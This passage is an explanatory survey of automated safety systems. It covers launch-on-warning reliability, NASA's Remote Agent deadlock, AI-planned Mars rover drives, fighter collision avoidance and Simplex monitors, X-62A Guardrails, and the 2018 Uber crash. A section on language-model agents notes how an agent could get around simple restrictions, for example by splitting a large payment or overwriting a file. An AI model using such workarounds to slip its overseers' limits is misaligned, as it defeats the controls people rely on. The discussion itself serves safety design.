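But the two sides were partly judging different systems. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally and asked whether anyone could rely on the shield to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The Eastport group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought they would be useful if they made a Soviet attack less certain to succeed. A false alarm would also matter less, since the orbiting weapons could not damage anything on the ground. Firing them at the moon by mistake would waste ammunition, whereas an equivalent mistake by a launch-on-warning system would start a nuclear war. The panel still wanted people to control the release of weapons, and suggested that the new sensors could give leaders more time to decide and need not trigger any automatic response.

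### Whether "never" follows

Thompson showed that nobody can guarantee an infallible warning system, but he concluded that nobody can have a *reliable* one, which is a much stronger claim. People are fallible too, and neither the staff at NORAD nor the radar's designers had anticipated the moonrise. A planner could reasonably reply that the computer only has to make fewer mistakes than the officers it replaces.

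The 148 conferences about possible attacks that the Harvard Crimson reported come to about 100 a year, and none concerned a real attack on the United States. If a computer had judged these cases and wrongly confirmed one in 1,000, it would have started a nuclear war about once every ten years. For that to happen only once in 1,000 years, the computer could wrongly confirm no more than one case in 100,000.

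Nobody could establish such a low rate from experience. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Establishing the rate would therefore require about 300,000 alarms without a mistake, which would take about 3,000 years at the rate of alarms in 1979 and 1980. Simulated alarms would be quicker, but would include only situations that somebody had imagined.

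Officers handled all 148 cases without starting a war, but by the same rule this shows only that their error rate was below about 2%. They were also not working under a policy that required an immediate launch. Comparing error rates is the right test in principle, but nobody has the data to do it for this decision.

People may have contributed something a rule-based system would have lacked. Suppose a radar never misses an attack, raises a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000, and faces a real attack on one night in 100,000. In 100,000 nights it will give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. Knowing where Khrushchev is reduces that chance further. A programmer could easily write a rule about the enemy leader's whereabouts, but would have to think of it in advance, whereas Slemon apparently thought of it during the alarm.

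In saying "not ever," Thompson also assumes a system that works from a list of situations. A trained neural network can respond sensibly to many situations that nobody listed, so his first condition no longer rules out a good answer. His second condition still applies, because engineers have no real nuclear attacks to train or test a network on and would have to invent them, as Wiener pointed out about war games in 1960.

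Keeping a person in the decision helps only if that person can catch the computer's errors. Suppose the computer wrongly confirms one of those 100 yearly cases. If a person checks separate evidence and wrongly agrees only once in 1,000 times, a false launch will occur about once in 1,000 years. If the person sees only the computer's display and accepts it half the time, a false launch will occur about every two years. Supervisors can also stop paying attention, as happened in the 2018 Uber crash. A person with eight minutes and one screen may therefore add very little safety. More time would help much more. A country can gain that time by keeping enough weapons where a first strike cannot destroy them, such as in submarines, so that it can wait to see whether an attack is real.

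### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far promised to keep people in the decision to use nuclear weapons, without saying how much time or information those people should have. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision, according to the White House's written account and China's own summary. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it included no way to check whether either side kept to it.

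In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi put two further measures in writing: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the closely matching texts that the White House and the Chinese State Council published. During a false alarm, each side could use the incident channel to ask the other what was happening. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) covers China's account of the talks, which also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

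The broadest commitment is the least well documented. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement between them on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The article relies on this interview for its account of the agreement and cites no written text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

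Bessent's wording covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it may require less human control. In the same interview he also spoke only of "major" military operations, which would leave smaller ones to machines. And a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. An officer with eight minutes to approve a launch and only the computer's assessment to rely on would fit Bessent's description, but would not meet Thompson's requirement that people be able to supervise the system effectively.

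## Remote Agent, the spacecraft software that diagnosed faults

People on Earth often cannot step in quickly enough to save a distant spacecraft. Radio signals can take minutes or hours to arrive, and a planet may block them. In May 1999 NASA tested Remote Agent, a knowledge-based system that could deal with some faults without waiting for help. It controlled parts of Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. Remote Agent responded correctly to four simulated hardware faults, but an error in its own program stopped it within a day, and people on the ground had to find that error.

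### A model instead of rules

NASA normally controls a spacecraft by sending it a long list of timed commands. If something fails, the spacecraft usually switches to a safe state and waits for ground staff to work out what happened. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) puts the ground crews of traditional planetary missions at 100 to 300 people. Some manoeuvres also leave no time to wait. The Cassini probe, for example, had to enter orbit around Saturn while the planet blocked its contact with Earth.

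Engineers could have written if-then rules for dealing with faults, but a long mission can produce more combinations of failures than anyone could list. Remote Agent's builders, at NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), instead gave it *models*, general descriptions of how the parts of the spacecraft behave and connect. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that a rule contains only the response its author chose, whereas a program with a model can work out a response for itself. Remote Agent had three main parts:

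- **The planner** turned goals, such as running the engine for at most 12 hours, into a schedule of tasks. This took 50 to 90 minutes.
- **The executive** broke each task down into commands, ran several tasks at once and checked that the conditions they needed still held.
- **Livingstone** compared sensor readings with its model of the spacecraft, inferred what had failed and suggested repairs.

If a repair worked, the executive continued with the same plan. If none did, it dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and sent the planner a request for a new plan that accounted for the broken part.

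Choosing a repair requires considering the whole spacecraft, because one repair can cause another problem. On Deep Space 1, the same electronics board controlled the pivots of the engine and of the solar panels. Resetting the board could fix a fault in the engine's pivot, but it also temporarily cut off control of the panels.

### How Livingstone worked out what had failed

In Livingstone's models, each component had a set of possible states, or *modes*. In a model of Cassini's main engine, a valve could be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. Each mode had simple consequences, such as no flow through a closed valve, and the model did not need exact pressures or flow rates. Livingstone searched for combinations of modes that fitted both the commands and the sensor readings.

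Suppose the executive commands a fuel valve to open, but the flow sensor reads zero. The reading should be above zero if the tank has fuel, the valve is open and the sensor works, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. If the tank is full, the two main explanations are a valve stuck closed and a failed sensor. Muscettola and colleagues note that sensors are often less reliable than the hardware they measure, so the zero reading alone doesn't show that the valve is stuck.

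Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, describe how Livingstone ranked such candidates using Bayes' rule. Each candidate's score is

(probability of the fault) × (probability of the reading, given the fault).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the valve sticks once in 1,000 operations, the sensor fails three times in 1,000, and a failed sensor reads zero half the time. The stuck valve scores 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, and the failed sensor scores 0.003 × 0.5 = 0.0015. The failed sensor is therefore the more likely fault, by 60% to 40%.

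Now suppose an accelerometer also shows that the engine is producing no thrust. A stuck valve explains both readings. If the valve were working and the flow sensor had failed, fuel would still be flowing and the engine would be producing thrust, so the accelerometer would have to be faulty too. If the accelerometer is as unreliable as the flow sensor, the score for two failed sensors is 0.0015 × 0.0015 = 0.00000225, which makes a stuck valve about 440 times as likely as two failed sensors.

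The officers who dismissed the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 reasoned similarly when they checked the alarm against other sensors. The calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If both draw power through the same faulty switch, the switch is a third possible cause, but Livingstone can diagnose it only if the switch is in the model. Deep Space 1's model therefore covered part of the power system as well as the sensors. The second probability in the formula was also hard to estimate unless the fault made the reading certain or impossible, and Williams and Nayak left that problem to further research.

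Livingstone then looked for the repair that would use up the fewest resources. Cassini had two main engines, and some of the valves leading to them could change position only once. If the left engine failed, the best repair was to fire only the two single-use valves that would open a path to the right engine and leave the others unused.

Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components and an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 3 × 10^43 combinations of modes, so checking them all would have been impractical. But once the program finds that a full tank, an open valve and a working sensor cannot all be present, it can skip every combination that contains all three. In seven simulated failures, Livingstone made each diagnosis in less than six seconds and had to check only 4 to 16 combinations.

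Livingstone's models also included an "unknown" failure mode, which fitted any behaviour. Livingstone could therefore diagnose a component as failed even if nobody had foreseen how it would fail. This partly answers Thompson's objection that designers will always leave something out, since they no longer have to list every fault. But they still have to list the components, and Livingstone could not predict what a component in the unknown mode would do next.

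### The flight

Remote Agent controlled only some of the spacecraft's systems, including the camera and the ion engine, which produces a weak thrust for long periods. The spacecraft's conventional fault protection or the ground staff could shut Remote Agent down with a single command. The engineers had planned a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day one. They cut the longer trial to two days because the mission's managers restricted how Remote Agent could use the camera and engine. An unrelated fault on the spacecraft then left no time for the 12-hour trial.

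The trial began on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999. Almost immediately, the engineers became worried because the planner was searching for a plan differently than it had in tests. The plan turned out to be correct. The search differed because the spacecraft had a different file of target asteroids from the test computer, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admitted that their discomfort was surprisingly similar to the objections of people who distrusted autonomous software.

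The engineers could not count on the hardware failing during the trial, so they fed Remote Agent false readings that imitated four faults. One, a camera fault, came in the first run, and the other three came in a second run on Friday.

| Simulated fault | What Remote Agent did |
|---|---|
| The camera's power switch stuck on | Tried several times to turn the camera off, concluded that the switch had stuck, and made a new plan with the camera on |
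| A device stopped communicating | Reset the device's connection |
| A sensor gave a false reading | Identified the sensor as faulty and ignored it |
| A thruster valve stuck closed | Inferred that one of two valves had stuck, and switched to a way of steering that would work whichever it was |

The thruster fault shows that a diagnosis only has to be precise enough to choose a repair. Livingstone's diagnosis was sufficient even though the software could not determine which of the two valves had stuck.

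JPL reported that Remote Agent found the correct response in every case. It had met an estimated 70% of its test objectives by the end of the first run and all of them by the end of the second. The objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board and replanning after a failure, so meeting all of them is not a measure of reliability. The engineers had also chosen and rehearsed faults that the models covered. Even if they had picked the faults at random, four successes out of four would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

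### The deadlock

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, ground staff realised that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger, but the executive had stopped carrying out its plan.

The executive consisted of several *processes*, parts of a program that take turns using the computer. Two of them coordinated their work by sending each other signals. A process with nothing to do could go to sleep until a signal woke it. To avoid missing a signal that arrived while it was busy, it first checked a counter, which went up with every signal. The error lay in the gap between checking the counter and going to sleep:

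1. Process A checked the counter, found no new signal and prepared to sleep.
2. Before A fell asleep, the computer switched to process B, which sent A a signal. The counter went up, but the signal had no sleeping process to wake.
3. The computer switched back to A, which went to sleep without checking the counter again.
4. B waited for A's next signal, while A waited for B's.

Neither could continue, a situation programmers call a *deadlock*. They can prevent it by putting the check and the sleep in a *critical section*, which other processes cannot interrupt.

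Remote Agent sent a message to Earth for every significant event. The engineers could tell from these messages that the executive was still running and had not abandoned its plan, which ruled out several explanations. They sent it simple commands to get more information and then ended the run. By late Tuesday afternoon they had found the missing critical section, according to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*.

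Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the deadlock did not appear in more than 300 hours of ground testing on the flight system testbed. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 hours without a deadlock shows only that the rate is probably below one per 100 hours. At one per 100 hours, a two-day run would still have about a 38% chance of a deadlock. The rate might also have been different in space, because small changes in a computer's workload affect when it switches between processes.

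The engineers quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers refused to send it because it had not been tested enough. They accepted a new six-hour set of goals, which the engineers had written and tested overnight. Remote Agent ran again on Friday with a known error in its program, and the engineers had a procedure ready in case it deadlocked again. Changing Remote Agent's goals was much easier than changing how it worked. This lends some support to McCarthy's idea that people should be able to instruct a program by telling it what they want, although his method would not have repaired the deadlock.

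Another problem occurred on Friday, when a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent. This made Remote Agent's record of the engine wrong but did no harm. Bernard and colleagues had known that lost messages could cause this. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have solved it, but they had considered that beyond the scope of the experiment.

### An error that a model checker had found before

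Two years earlier, researchers at Ames had used SPIN to find the same kind of error in another part of the executive. SPIN is a *model checker*, which takes a simplified version of a program and explores every order in which the steps of its processes can run.

Two processes with ten steps each can take turns in 184,756 orders, and one test run covers only one of them. But many of these orders lead to the same situation. The two processes can be in only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, although the values of their variables multiply this number. A model checker stores the situations it has reached and so explores each one only once. The models of the executive had between 3,000 and 200,000 situations, and SPIN checked each model in 20 seconds or less.

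Havelund and colleagues needed about 12 person-weeks to turn some 3,000 lines of the program into a 500-line model. Using the model checker SPIN, they then found five errors, including four timing errors that ordinary tests would probably have missed. One was in a process that checked whether the spacecraft was still in the state its current tasks required. If a fault occurred just after the process had determined that it should sleep, the process went to sleep anyway and missed the fault. Havelund and colleagues recommended fixing this with a critical section.

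Checking part of the executive with SPIN did not prevent the deadlock in flight, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis ended. The researchers had wanted to evaluate SPIN and did not have the resources to check the whole executive.

After the deadlock, the Ames researchers gave themselves a weekend to find the error without talking to Remote Agent's engineers. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and another built a model of them without knowing what the first group suspected. By Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. The result is impressive, but the test was not completely blind, since both groups knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997. The method can also miss errors, because the researchers simplified the program by hand without proving that every error would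 also appear in the model.

### What Remote Agent did not model

Livingstone could not have diagnosed the deadlock. It compared the spacecraft's behaviour with the commands that the executive had sent. The executive had turned the engine on and never sent the command to turn it off, so the engine was still running, as the model predicted. Remote Agent did represent some of its own activities, since the planner set aside time for making the next plan, but it had no model of how its processes might block each other.

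A separate timer could have caught this failure without diagnosing it, by shutting down the engine when a step in the plan was overdue. A check on whether the software was still running would have missed the failure, because the software had not stopped. Fighter aircraft now carry simple monitors that can override the pilot.

The engineers' testing had a similar gap, because they concentrated on the models of the spacecraft and tested the programs that reasoned with those models mostly as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues concluded that engineers should have used formal methods on those programs, which justify the expense because they can stay the same from one mission to the next. Giving Remote Agent a model of its own program might also have helped, but the software that used this model could have had timing errors too.

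### AI-planned drives on Mars

In December 2025 NASA used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan two drives for its Perseverance rover on Mars, but checked the plans on Earth before the rover followed them. NASA reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. These were the first AI-planned drives on another planet.

Human planners normally study images of the ground and mark a series of points for the rover to follow. Claude did this using orbital images and slope measurements. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude also wrote the rover's commands, and criticised and revised its own route. Engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables.

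The engineers made only minor changes to the routes. In one place, pictures from the rover's own cameras showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers planned that stretch more precisely. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did an earlier rover, Spirit, in 2009. Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures, so it could not have used their details, however carefully it criticised its route.

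These drives were easier to supervise than Remote Agent's flight, because a parked rover can wait while people check its next route. The engineers estimated that using Claude would halve planning time, which would still leave them time to look at the ground-level pictures. But two successful drives are weak evidence of how often the checks would miss a dangerous route. The drives also did not test whether Claude could respond to a fault mid-drive, because it planned each route before the rover set off.

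## Automatic collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

People have time to check a parked rover's next drive, but a fighter pilot who passes out in a dive may hit the ground within seconds. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a program that takes over the controls when a crash is imminent. The earlier cases mostly involved people monitoring machines, but Auto GCAS monitors the pilot, and it has prevented real accidents.

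### A dive over Arizona

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly 9g, or nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe what happened next. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the student's instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. During the third call Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke up during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. (Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.)

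In what aviation experts call *controlled flight into terrain*, an aircraft that is working perfectly hits the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. According to Air Force figures quoted by Lockheed Martin, these accidents cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. An earlier system on the F-16 only gave warnings, and a pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep that these usually came late and that some were false.

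### How it decides when to act

Auto GCAS repeats the same calculation throughout a flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position, speed and direction from the navigation system.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, by rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5g.
3. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin.
4. If the path clears the terrain, it does nothing. If not, it flies the recovery, and hands back control once the aircraft is clear.

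The program predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery, rather than just extending its present course. A pilot flying straight at a mountain ten kilometres away is not yet in danger, because a pull-up would easily clear it.

A simplified calculation shows how much room a recovery needs. If the speed stays constant, the height lost in pulling out of a dive is

(*v*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)],

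where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *n* is the strength of the pull in g and *γ* is the angle of the dive. At 400 knots (206 metres per second), in a 45-degree dive, a 5g pull-out takes about 305 metres. If the aircraft first needs two seconds to roll upright, it loses another 290 metres or so. The program would therefore have to act about 600 metres above the ground, plus its safety margin. At 500 knots the pull-out alone would take about 480 metres.

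The F-16 version always uses the same manoeuvre. A turn might sometimes be a better escape, but engineers could test one fixed manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots recognised it from their training. Auto GCAS doesn't work out why the aircraft is diving, whereas Remote Agent diagnosed faults before choosing a repair.

### Why preventing collisions came third

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. A sudden 5g pull can itself cause an accident, for example during refuelling from a tanker, so the system must not act then. It must also stay inactive during landings, at very low speeds and when a component it relies on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit might make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

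The second requirement matters because pilots can turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that, in a psychological study of the system, one pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. As with missile warnings, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If a fleet made 150,000 flights a year, with one preventable crash among them, and the system wrongly took over on one flight in 10,000, there would be 15 false recoveries for every real one. (Fear of erratic braking led Uber to disable automatic emergency braking on its test cars while the computer was driving.)

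In 1995 researchers measured how late the system would have to act to avoid annoying pilots. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated its timing and their own anxiety. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

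In the 45-degree dive above, an aircraft descends about 220 metres in 1.5 seconds. Errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path all have to fit within that distance, unless the designers accept some nuisance recoveries. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes an ideal recovery that uses the strongest pull allowed and just touches the edge of a forbidden zone around the terrain, so the zone has to be large enough to cover every error. F-16 pilots can choose a smaller margin for low flying, which gives them less protection.

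### How many crashes it has prevented

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Tal Galaor, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, gave the same numbers as a minimum when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which may be an older count.

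These numbers depend on a judgement that each pilot would otherwise have crashed. That is hard to doubt in the Arizona case, but in other cases a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. A count of successes also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a failure rate. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these collisions, but a dozen saves are too few to confirm such a precise figure.

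Still, this is much stronger evidence than four simulated faults on a spacecraft, because the emergencies were real. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing the system, and that the system saved two other pilots within its first four months. The F-35 has since received a version, and Aviation Week reports that the Navy will add one to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

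### A simple program in charge of a complicated one

Auto GCAS is an example of a design called *Simplex*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in an influential 2001 article. A complicated controller runs the system as long as that is safe. A monitor checks for danger and, when necessary, switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. The complicated controller can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network.

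Sha illustrated the principle with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They can run the fast program first and give its output to the slow one, which finishes quickly if the list is already in order and repairs it if not. (They must also make sure that the fast program can't lose or alter any items.)

A moving vehicle needs a monitor that looks ahead, because it can be doomed before it has broken any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no driver could stop it. If the car can brake at rate *a* and is a distance *d* from the wall, its speed *v* is safe only while

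*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

With braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at that speed needs about 125 metres.

The monitor applies a similar test to each command before the vehicle carries it out. It predicts where the command would lead and simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. If the manoeuvre would still end safely, the command goes ahead; otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while it can still succeed. If the vehicle starts in a safe position and the predictions are accurate, it will always have a safe backup manoeuvre available, however badly the complicated controller behaves.

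Engineers using this design do not have to prove that the complicated controller is safe, or repeat the proof whenever they change it, which is a great advantage with neural networks. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it, because the guarantee no longer holds when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model.

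Researchers also put monitors around systems that learn by trial and error, which would otherwise have to try some dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous. Such a monitor, often called a *shield*, can remove unsafe actions from the learner's options or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. If a warehouse robot is learning to drive near a loading dock, for instance, the shield can block any move that would leave it unable to brake before the edge. But a robot that faces no consequences for unsafe choices may not learn to avoid the edge, so its designers have to penalise it each time the shield intervenes or keep the shield on permanently.

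### Guardrails on the X-62A

In September 2023, an AI system flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never needed to.

A year later, the Air Force's test pilot school used the same aircraft to test an automatic safeguard called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, instead of switching abruptly between them:

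command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, with *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*).

Here *h* is roughly the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and *β* sets how sharply Guardrails responds as that margin shrinks. If *β* is 1, the backup gets 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 61% at a margin of 0.5, and all of it at a margin of zero.

A human pilot flew these tests and tried to break the limits. In one, Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. In others, it also had to keep the aircraft out of a restricted area and limit the force on the pilot to 4g. It kept the aircraft within the altitude and area limits throughout, although the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot tried to descend past the floor.

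The force went over its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept its own commands within the limit, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the modeled one. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes and suggest adding a margin to prevent these overshoots. Even 14 successes in 14 tests would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, though most pilots would not try so hard to cause a failure.

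AI systems have flown the X-62A again since then. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights. The intercepts are evidence of how well an AI can fly, but they do not show how often a safeguard would catch its mistakes.

### What a simple monitor needs

Ground collision is an unusually easy hazard to guard against automatically. Engineers can define it exactly, and instruments can measure how close it is. Climbing nearly always avoids it if the program acts early enough. The monitor can also be far simpler than what it monitors, since it needs a map and one manoeuvre but no information about the pilot's mission. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and describes the human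 pilot as the "black-box" part of the system.

Launch on warning fails at least two of these conditions. No instrument measures whether a country is really under attack, and both firing and waiting could be disastrous, so there is no safe fallback.

Even a simple condition can go wrong if instruments measure a substitute for the thing that matters. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, describes the Lufthansa Airbus that landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. To prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, its designers had made the system block it until both main landing-gear legs were carrying weight. The aircraft touched down on one side first, on a wet runway, and about nine seconds passed before the other leg met the condition. It ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The safeguard worked as specified, but an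 aircraft can be on the ground before both legs are compressed.

### Open-ended work

These conditions are much harder to meet when a language model works as an agent, for example by running a company's accounts. No instrument measures "harm to the company", and a monitor able to judge every transaction might have to be as complicated as the agent. Stopping the agent may also do damage. If it halts halfway through moving customer records to a new database, it may leave both copies unusable.

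In October 2000 Harper repeated fellow safety engineers' strict advice to first try to design the AI out of a dangerous system. If the customer refuses, the engineers should isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional components, and if they can't do that, they should withdraw from the project. Applied literally, this advice would rule out many uses of language models.

A less drastic reply is that people can still guard against many hazards one at a time, without defining harm in general. The company could refuse payments above $1,000, keep a backup that the agent cannot reach, and let the agent contact only approved addresses. Each safeguard can be simple and often has a harmless fallback, such as holding a payment until a person approves it.

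This is a good reply, but restrictions on software are easier to get around than a minimum distance from the ground. An aircraft can't hit a mountain without first getting close to it, so measuring that distance covers every way of hitting it. A software agent that can't make a payment of $5,000 can make five payments of $1,000, and one that can't use the "delete" command may still be able to overwrite the file. A daily limit on the total leaving the account would stop the split payments, because it applies to the effect rather than to a particular command.

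Fences can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at the same time. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, so it may avoid the ground by entering the forbidden airspace. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost much more to develop. As with XCON's rules, the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of fences, and an agent's designers would have to decide which fence takes priority in each conflict.

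## The 2018 Uber crash and the limits of a human supervisor

Auto GCAS monitors a human pilot, but companies that test self-driving cars have usually put a person in the driver's seat to monitor the computer. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's program had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The operator could have taken control at any time by touching the brake or turning the wheel, but she was looking down.

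The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows what the program and its supervisor were each doing in the last few seconds before the crash.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left at a spot with no crosswalk. The car tracked her with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

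| Seconds before impact | How the program classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
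| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The program predicted an object's movement from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of its type. A vehicle in a lane, for example, normally continues along it. But every time the program reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the program treated Herzberg as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the program treated her as travelling along the lane like other traffic.

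Keeping Herzberg's old positions would probably have been enough to reveal the danger. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the left-hand kerb. At an ordinary walking pace of 4.6 feet per second, she would cover another 26 feet in 5.6 seconds. The car's lane began about 33 feet from the kerb, so a straight line through her first few positions would have ended in front of the car.

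The program also did not assign the goal of "crossing the road" to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. This omission differs from the failure to anticipate the rising moon in 1960 because Uber knew about jaywalkers. Its operators met them regularly, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to deal with them. In effect, Uber had left jaywalkers to the human supervisor.

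### Why the car did not brake

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the program detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking very abruptly. The program then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the program could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car made no sound to alert her when the delay began.

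After that second, the program still did not brake hard, because it was set to do so only if hard braking would avoid the collision entirely. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, removing the delay alone would have helped very little, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. The car was about 22 metres from her when the program detected the emergency. If it had started braking immediately within that limit, it would still have reached her at about 35 mph. Without the limit, immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have slowed it to about 17 mph.

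The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's program was driving. Uber put the one-second delay in its program because it feared needless braking. The NTSB gives different reasons for switching off Volvo's system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

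Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, also found that the system would avoid a crash dummy or slow the car significantly. By the time Uber resumed testing that December, it had solved both technical obstacles by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority.

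### What the supervisor was doing

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed that while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. She last looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

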